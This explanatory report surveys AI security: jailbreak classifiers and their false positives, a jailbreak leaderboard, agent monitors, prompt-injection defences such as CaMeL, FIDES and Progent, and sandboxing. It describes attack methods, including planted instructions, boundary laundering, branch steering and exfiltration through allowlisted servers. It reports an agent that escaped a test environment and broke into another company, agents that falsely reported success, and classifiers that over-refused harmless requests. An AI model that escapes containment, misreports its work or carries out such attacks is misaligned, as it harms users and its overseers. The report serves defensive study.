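Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. This makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. If the margin is wide, an attacker who finds a wording that gets slightly more past the classifier than Anthropic intended still gets only harmless extra answers. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. By June 30, it considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor.

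Ordinary users bear the burden of the margin. At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but in biology they blocked almost everything. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and was switched to the weaker model, according to Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with him, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Gleave thinks wide margins can work in biology but not in cybersecurity, because malicious code can closely resemble ordinary system software and AI developers earn much of their money from coding. Anthropic nevertheless set a wide margin for cybersecurity, which affected programmers too. When the company fixed a reported weakness during Fable 5's suspension in June, the new classifier blocked the technique used to exploit it more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

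False positives can also hurt defenders. According to Gleave, after one of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had to investigate with an open-weight model because closed models refused to help. Falling back to a weaker model is better than refusing in such a case, but only if the weaker model can do the analysis and doesn't also refuse.

Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier on new data, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The remaining fallbacks now go to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often it misses attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction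 came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive boundary.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though it is still not allowed to develop ways to exploit them.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic would do this by changing their prompts, by light fine-tuning, or by adding steering vectors, which are fixed patterns that shift a model's internal activity. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Such a safeguard may be triggered outside the model but take effect inside it. Its false positives are also worse than those of a visible fallback, because users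 who get poor answers without a notice cannot know they have anything to complain about.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four products

Most of these figures come from the company that sells the product. In July 2026, FAR.AI published an independent comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined 67 mostly public jailbreak techniques into 1,500 composite attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They tested these on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber harm. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these areas.

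To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and then on the full set.

| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
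| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be calculated. The estimates are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for comparing products than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24 for the cyber requests alone.

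The counts for the two weaker products are probably too low. FAR.AI graded the answers with language models, which missed 23.6% of the successes that people recognised. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that scored 75% would have actually succeeded about 98% of the time.

The leaderboard also leaves out adaptive attacks, which are more expensive but work better against strong defences. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health." Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break the strongest products within weeks.

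FAR.AI tested whole products, so its results cannot show how much of the protection came from the weights and how much from classifiers. It graded the replies from each company's service, and a refusal counted the same whichever part of the product caused it. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, and OpenAI concentrated on classifiers for GPT-5.6, but both companies also improved their training over the same period. Running the same attacks on Fable 5 with its classifiers switched off would show how much they add to that model's protection.

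Open-weight models provide some indirect evidence of how well trained limits hold without classifiers, since classifiers are optional on these models. According to Gleave, FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. But these models may have had weaker safety training than hosted models, and an attacker with the weights can use methods that don't work on a hosted model.

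Differences between areas suggest that protection depends on where developers put their effort. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. Gleave notes that most developers started with biology, where safe questions are also easier to tell from dangerous ones than in chemistry.

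Later tests cover newer models but measure how often single jailbreak attempts succeed. One success may yield only one answer, so these rates cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a 1.4% chance of getting help with a chemical weapon and a 2.9% chance with a biological one. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances are 5.7% and 6.2%. In a Gray Swan contest that same month, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's limits. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

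For a decade, Gleave expected attackers to keep the advantage, but he has changed his mind about one problem: models giving detailed help with harmful projects over many messages. To get such help, an attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor. This argument is much weaker for agents. An email assistant can leak the client list with one short tool call, which may contain nothing that looks dangerous.

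### Monitors that judge actions

An action monitor reviews what an agent is about to do. It has an advantage over an output classifier because the harness can hold a tool call until the monitor has checked all of it, while the classifier must judge an answer from its opening words. But the monitor also has to determine whether the user wanted the action, which is often harder than recognising instructions for a weapon.

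Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example in wide use. Anthropic designed it for situations without a sandbox or similar barrier. It catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, but also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 20 are overeager. At these rates, auto mode would block about 17 of the 20 and let 3 through, and it would also block about 40 harmless commands. A person could review 57 blocked commands with some care, but could hardly do the same for 10,000 permission prompts. Over a long session of 200 harmless commands, though, the chance of at least one mistaken block is about 55% if the errors are independent. Whether 3 missed commands are acceptable depends on what the agent can reach, since one of them could delete a shared folder.

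The 83% figure covers agents that were too eager to finish a task. We can infer little from it about agents that follow an attacker's instructions or try to hide what they do.

In Claude Code and its office counterpart, Claude Cowork, a monitor can also check a tool's output for planted instructions before it reaches the acting model. Anthropic recommends running this check live, despite the delay, because a log reviewed later may contain only a normal, authorised call. It considers a small, fast model sufficient.

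A monitor can also read the acting model's written reasoning. Gleave considers this the best single safeguard if the model has to reason before it answers, because even a jailbroken model's reasoning usually includes the harmful thing it is about to do. As a second safeguard, he would train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves its decisions and gives the monitor clearer text. In December 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

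Some researchers go further and design protocols that treat the acting model as untrusted and have another model check its work. Such checks help only if someone has set them up to run in time. In the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and Gleave blames a lack of internal monitoring at OpenAI more than any unexpected behaviour by the model.

Monitors that compare an action with the user's request fail when the request itself is the attack, as in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with the pasted prompt. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defences in that case were to keep the employee's credentials out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing connection.

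## Can system design make prompt injection harmless even if the model is fooled?

Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach protects them even when an attack fools the model. Several research designs apply the same idea to everything an agent reads. They assume that planted instructions will sometimes mislead a model, and restrict the system so that a misled model can do little harm. For example, if the model that reads the supplier's email has no tool for sending files, it cannot forward the contracts folder even if the email fools it.

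### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes prompt injection to agents combining the user's request and the contents of emails or web pages into one sequence of tokens. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably follow instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another.

In April 2023 he proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $summary1, and the privileged model works only with the name.

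Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to send Priya a summary of a supplier's email. The privileged model has the quarantined model write the summary, then calls the sending tool with Priya's address and the placeholder $summary1. The software replaces the placeholder with the summary when it sends the message. If the supplier's email contains a planted instruction to forward the contracts folder, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can ruin the summary but cannot forward anything.

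Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this pattern and closed it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model isn't allowed to read the notes, so the quarantined model has to look up both. If somebody has planted a false address in the notes, the quarantined model may return it, and the assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

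### How CaMeL sends Bob his document

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. The privileged model begins by turning the request into a program in a restricted version of Python. It has only the request and the descriptions of the tools, so it writes the whole program before anything opens the notes. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
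doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the second and third lines, it passes the notes to the quarantined model. The program can require the answer to be in a fixed format, such as a valid email address, so that it cannot contain a paragraph of instructions.

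The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. The tags record the value's sources and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so the address's tag traces it to the meeting notes.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Suppose the company's policy is that the agent may send a file only to people who already have permission to read it.

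| Value or decision | Honest notes | Notes with a planted address |
|---|---|---|
| Document name, from the notes | Project plan | Project plan |
| Address, from the notes | Bob's | The attacker's |
| Document, from the company's drive | Readable by the project team, including Bob | The same |
| Policy on the sending call | Allow | Deny, or ask the user |

The address has the same source in both columns, so the policy can't detect the attack from the source alone. It also needs the list of people who may read the file. If Bob is a new client who isn't on that list, the policy will also stop the honest request, and the user will have to approve the address. That works if the user reads it carefully, but people who get many such prompts often don't.

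An attacker could also change the document's name in the notes. If the new name is the salary file's and Bob has no access to that file, the policy denies the call. But if Bob is allowed to read both files, the call breaks no rule and he gets the wrong one.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in terms of a control-flow plan, a program fixed in advance that determines which tool calls run and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. CaMeL provides this property and also enforces a security policy S on every tool call. If S is empty, CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity.

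Planted text therefore cannot add a tool call that the program does not contain, but it can still influence which branch runs. If the program sends a reminder when an invoice is overdue, a false date in the invoice can trigger the reminder. Sending the assistant 300 hostile emails gives an outsider no better chance of adding a forwarding call than sending one, whereas with a trained constraint each attempt may add to the risk.

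An attack can still cause harm through a data flow that the policy permits. The quarantined model writes the summary for Priya, so a hostile email can make it report that the supplier has a new bank account. CaMeL delivers this false summary to Priya, who may then pay into that account. A policy could require message text to come only from trusted sources, but then the assistant could not summarise outside emails.

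The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. When an employee pastes a hostile prompt into the agent, as happened in Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, the privileged model treats it as the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, so only the policies could stop the theft.

According to a passage Willison quotes from the CaMeL paper, users must "codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison has worked in application security for two decades and doubts he could do this reliably himself. Without policies, the planted address in Bob's example works just as it did against the original two-model pattern.

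The interpreter can have faults too. Peters-Gill and colleagues report other researchers' criticism that CaMeL's tracking misses some indirect dependencies. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to false and changes it to true only if an email says so. If the email doesn't say so, "urgent" stays false because of the email's contents, but its tags don't include the email.

Writing the plan in advance also lets software inspect the entire plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's programs into a model of all their possible paths and check these against rules about order and completion. One example is a rule that every incident ticket must eventually be closed. A run-time monitor cannot enforce this rule, but a check of the plan can reject a program if any path never closes the ticket. It can then return that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. The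 closing step can still fail when it runs.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent. All three agents ran CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

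The database agent and the coordinator both treated the database's contents as untrusted, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the messaging agent. That agent treats messages from the coordinator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step. The applicants' data went to both Julie and an outside email address.

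The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text loses its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data, assuming the agents are flexible enough to pass results along. Their remedy gives every call between agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. Untrusted values travel with their tags in the data channel, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads those values.

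### What CaMeL costs and what it stops

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks are set in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Its attacks plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each environment's tools among several agents and ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each model, again without policies.

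| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL was a case of boundary laundering. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without protection probably reflects limited ability more than caution, since it completed only 28% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it.

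The researchers tested usefulness on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

So CaMeL reduces task completion the least for the strongest models, but on this benchmark it also improves their security the least. A company using GPT-5.5 would complete noticeably fewer tasks with CaMeL, and its attack rate was already zero without it. That zero is misleading, though, because nobody adapted AgentDojo's fixed attacks to the model. CaMeL gives the company protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a benchmark of old attacks cannot measure. This protection matters far more for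 an assistant that can make payments than for one that sorts newsletters.

Constraints do not always make an agent less useful. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested a business application that checked each proposed action against a typed contract, which specifies the inputs and permissions the action needs. The agent completed 23 of 25 tasks with all the checks on and 17 with some off. Specific error messages helped the model correct its requests, whereas without them it retried blindly or falsely reported success. With only 25 tasks, chance could explain part of the difference, and the study was about unreliable models rather than attackers. But CaMeL loses usefulness mainly because it has to plan before reading, which a permission check alone does not require.

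### Simpler patterns for narrower agents

Many agents need something much simpler than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
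|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Get a wrong item from the list, through the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Have their own document counted wrongly |
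| Two models | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Change the value behind a name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change values the program uses, within its policies |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the step before the removal |

Suppose an employee wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and another model, which never reads the rejected files, prepares the email. A hostile file can at most get itself included, which its sender could also have achieved by sending a real invoice. The model that writes the email must also not read free text from the accepted files, because that text could contain injected instructions.

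Context minimisation is the only one of the six aimed mainly at attacks in the user's own prompt. In the paper's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the question into a database search and then deletes the question, so the attempt at persuasion is gone before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They advise building agents that can do less. An assistant limited to a short list of actions can be very secure, but it would not meet the needs of a company that wants it to handle whatever arrives in the inbox.

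### FIDES puts labels on data

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose its next step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it is trustworthy. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose the assistant summarises the draft budget together with a supplier's email:

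{employee, Priya, finance director} ∩ {employee, supplier} = {employee}

The assistant may then show the summary to the employee but not send it to Priya, because she was not a recipient of the supplier's email. If anyone who could have written either document is untrusted, the whole summary is untrusted too, because that person could have influenced it.

Under two rules based on these labels, the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that action, and it may send information only to people whom the label allows to read it. An ordinary agent following these rules would lose most of its tools as soon as it opened an outside email. FIDES prevents this by hiding untrusted results behind variable names, as in the two-model pattern, while leaving trusted results visible to the planning model.

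On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the results were as follows. The completion rates are simple averages over the four environments, in runs without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with both rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 50% |

The rules alone stopped every attack but halved the agent's usefulness, and hiding untrusted data recovered only about 8 points. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES did 16 points better than the ordinary agent under the same rules. Blocking every attack depends on the labels being right. For this test, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, but a company has no list of the places attackers will use.

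FIDES guarantees only that secret data does not flow directly into a place where outsiders can read it. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that data. For example, if the assistant orders more parts only when a confidential forecast is good, an order reveals that the forecast is good. A blanket ban would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive to be practical.

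### Progent limits the tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls without changing the agent itself. In the current version, a language model writes rules for each task that specify which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A deterministic program blocks every call that no rule allows.

Progent's main example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the language model proposes rules that also allow reading emails and sending Slack messages. Another program, called a solver, checks whether new rules permit anything the old ones did not. If they do, the change needs approval from a person or an automatic setting. If they only remove permissions, Progent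 applies them at once. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the rules do not allow sending email. Even if the instruction leads the model that updates the rules to propose allowing it, the solver will flag the change.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Its guarantee is narrower than CaMeL's, because the acting model still reads the hostile text and may misuse any call the rules allow. In the example, an attacker could fully control the text of the Slack message. The guarantee disappears if the company sets the system to automatically approve every expansion of the rules.

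These designs may not work as well on other agents. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of them on agents that work through a command line. A gate modelled on CaMeL hardly changed the rate of successful attacks, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Of the defences added in the test, only training the model against injection measurably improved security. However, the gate copied only CaMeL's frozen policy, without its interpreter or quarantined model, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to the adaptations it tested. Command-line agents are also hard to secure with rules about tool calls, because a single tool can do almost anything.

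### Agents that click through websites

Planning in advance seems hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They normally check the screen after every click to choose the next one, and anything on the screen may be hostile. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) nevertheless adapts CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts, such as a cookie notice or a failed login. A quarantined model reads the screen and answers the program's queries, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where a button is.

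These programs are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches on AgentDojo, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The system needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version built on FIDES needed 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history.

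Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The 57% is the share of 109 tasks that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent completed in at least one of five attempts. With a single attempt, it completed 28.4%. Achieving the higher figure in practice requires a way to pick out the plan that works, which is difficult when the failed plans also click on things in a real account.

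The fixed program prevents injected actions but does not prevent branch steering, in which an attacker gets the agent to take a branch that the program already contains. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice led the agent to click through to the attacker's website. Neither comparing the screen with the page's underlying code nor asking a second model reliably stopped such attacks. CaMeL would normally use a policy to block harmful actions, but policies are of limited use here because "click at this position" could mean closing a notice or confirming a payment, whereas a tool name like "send_email" indicates what the tool does.

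### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The main objection to these designs is that they suit only tasks whose steps the user's request already determines, such as "send Bob the document", and not open-ended ones like "deal with the emails that came in overnight". Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, add that harmless surprises, such as a missing software package, also break fixed plans. They conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to change both their plans and their policies during a task.

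In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo does not reveal this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. They built 60 tasks that all require this. Each task also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as one on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores every instruction it reads will fail. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks. Progent's usefulness also dropped sharply, because accurate rules were harder to write with more tools. The comparison used GPT-4o, and stronger models write better plans. But *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences cannot support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

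Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the same weakness with current models. Most of CaMeL's failures in their tests came from committing to a plan before reading any data. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby period, and the program continued because it had no check for this.

The objection is partly right, but fewer tasks are out of reach than it suggests. The proportions reported by Costa and colleagues imply that about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need different steps depending on the data, while AgentDyn counts only six. The definitions differ, probably because a program can often handle such a task with a branch written in advance. For example, "if there is a meeting request in my inbox, add it to my calendar" needs only one branch.

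FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information reach the planning model. The quarantined model reads the emails and says only whether they contain a meeting request, yes or no. An attacker can falsify the answer but cannot fit an instruction into one bit. If the planner offers a menu of eight tasks, the attacker controls at most three bits and can only choose among actions the planner was already willing to take. The menu has to stay short and exclude dangerous actions. Short pieces of free text are riskier. In a post about the six design patterns, Willison (2025) questions a proposal to let a coding agent read function names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation, because a name that long could suggest a harmful command.

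When the agent must replan, something has to judge whether the new plan still serves the user. Progent refers added permissions to an approver. Xiang and colleagues would let a language model make some of these decisions, but would show it only a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw text of emails or web pages. This would give an attacker much less room to influence the decision. But the model can still judge wrongly, so this part of the system reduces the risk of a successful attack without ruling it out.

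No design can separate instructions from data when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. If an employee says "do whatever Alice's email asks", the text of that email is supposed to steer the agent. FIDES blocked several banking tasks in which the user asked the agent to read a file and act on it, and Costa and colleagues consider those failures correct. The company could instead label authenticated messages from Alice as trusted, which would make the task possible but would also let anyone who broke into her account give the agent orders.

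## How far do permissions and sandboxes contain an agent?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent control which tool calls an agent can make, but this helps little when a single tool, such as a command line, can do almost anything. Containment works at a lower level, by limiting the files, accounts and network connections that the agent's code can reach. In a May 2026 account of its products, Anthropic separates the chance that an agent fails from the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance of failure, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

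### What each control stops

Suppose the email assistant can also run code, for example to turn a month of invoices into a spreadsheet. The company can require human approval before each command, and it can also limit what the assistant's credentials allow. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the requester's identity to a service. A scoped credential works only for certain actions or files, or for a limited time. If the assistant's token only allows it to read the invoices folder, the file server will block any attempt to delete an invoice or open a contract, whatever instructions the supplier's email contains.

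An operating-system sandbox limits every program the agent starts. Programs can open files and network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the sandbox makes the kernel block any request outside set limits. This closes a gap in permission checks on tools, because an agent blocked from opening a file with one tool cannot open it with another. But the agent's code still shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape the sandbox.

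A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over the virtual machine must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs it, to reach the real computer. Virtual machines take longer to start than ordinary sandboxes.

Egress control usually sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that compares each destination with a list of allowed addresses.

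| Control | What it stops, whatever the model intends | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Any action the person refuses | The person approves a harmful action |
| Scoped credential | Actions the credential does not cover | Harmful actions that it does cover |
| Operating-system sandbox | Access to files and connections outside its limits | Damage to files within the limits, or a flaw in the shared kernel |
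| Virtual machine | Access to anything on the real computer that nobody has shared with it | Damage to shared folders, or a flaw in the hypervisor |
| Egress control | Connections to addresses that are not on the list | Data sent to an address that is |

None of the last four controls depends on why the agent wants something.

### Approval fatigue

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Most users were developers, who could judge the commands. Within weeks, though, they were paying less attention to the approval prompts, a problem called approval fatigue.

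The approval rate of about 93% does not by itself prove that users were careless, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a very careful user might approve just as many. The loss of attention is more worrying, because users are more likely to approve a harmful command when it is the eightieth prompt of the day than when it is the third.

Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace, but it has no network access by default. The agent no longer has to ask about actions within these limits, and permission prompts fell by 84%. The remaining prompts are mostly about steps that go beyond the sandbox. The 84% figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevents.

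Experienced users switch on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise the whole job instead of each step. Anthropic doubts this kind of supervision will stay effective as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

### A fixed boundary for office workers

Claude Cowork does general office work. Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so it gave the product a boundary that does not depend on their decisions. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user chose to share. Administrators at the user's company can restrict which folders users may share, and a folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a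 more limited token for each session.

The two products also differ in who can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can cause a command to run outside it. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and no component could grant an exception, but the user had no agent when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside, and says this made little difference to security.

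Isolation also makes an agent harder for the company's security team to monitor. Security software on the employee's computer cannot inspect the inside of the virtual machine, so it may not detect an agent that is damaging the shared folder. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### How files left through an approved address

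Cowork's egress control allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot work without them. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to an Anthropic account controlled by the attacker. The sandbox was working as designed when its proxy let the upload through, because the destination was on the list of allowed servers.

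Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address. Anthropic's servers run the model, but they also store files for any customer with an account. The email assistant could have the same problem. If the company allows a popular file-sharing site so that the assistant can download suppliers' catalogues, and the site accepts uploads from anyone with an account, the company has also allowed the assistant to upload the client list there.

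To fix Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy that forwards requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. The rule now restricts which account a request uses as well as where it goes. The proxy has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

A rule about web addresses in the ordinary Claude chat had a similar gap. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, along with some links found on web pages (Willison, 2026). If a hostile page persuaded Claude to put private data into a new address and visit it, the software would block the visit. But Ayush Paul discovered that allowing links from web pages left a way around the rule.

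Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let Claude Code run code from a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code load a project's settings only after the user has agreed.

Anthropic found that the hypervisors and other established isolation software it used held up, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is unsurprising, because skilled attackers have tested the established software for years. A company setting up an email assistant would do well to use existing isolation software and focus its own checks on the lists, proxies and exceptions it adds.

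### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

An agent that repairs live systems cannot be isolated from them. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, or keeping online services running) has tools, a place to run code and access to systems that customers depend on. Microsoft gives it narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and requires a human to approve changes. After a year of use, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) concluded in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that these restrictions were not enough on their own.

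If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system manually. An agent with permanent credentials can work alone but can also do more harm. Microsoft looked for a middle way by moving control from the model to the runtime, the software and environment in which the agent's actions take effect. Its engineers assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, either by mistake or because hostile text in a log misled it, and they do not rely on prompts to prevent this. They also distrust any control inside an environment that the agent can inspect or change, because the agent might need only one tool call to get around it. They still want a person to approve serious, irreversible actions.

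Microsoft and Anthropic came to similar conclusions about approval, and both try to enforce limits where the agent cannot change them. But their agents need different limits. Cowork can do most of its work in an environment that contains only one of the user's folders, so confining it to that folder also limits most of the damage it could do. The SRE agent's job is to change the same systems it could break. A boundary that let it restart a faulty server would also let it restart a healthy one, so the runtime has to restrict individual actions too.

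### Misuse without leaving the sandbox

The email assistant can leak the client list without leaving its sandbox, while every program involved works normally. It needs only the mailbox it already has, the company's mail server and an address to send the list to.

CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which part of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, and a separate control has to limit what the agent may do there. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. For example, the email assistant might be allowed to share the draft budget on this employee's behalf if the recipient works in finance. When one agent passes work to another, the second should never receive more authority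 than the first had.

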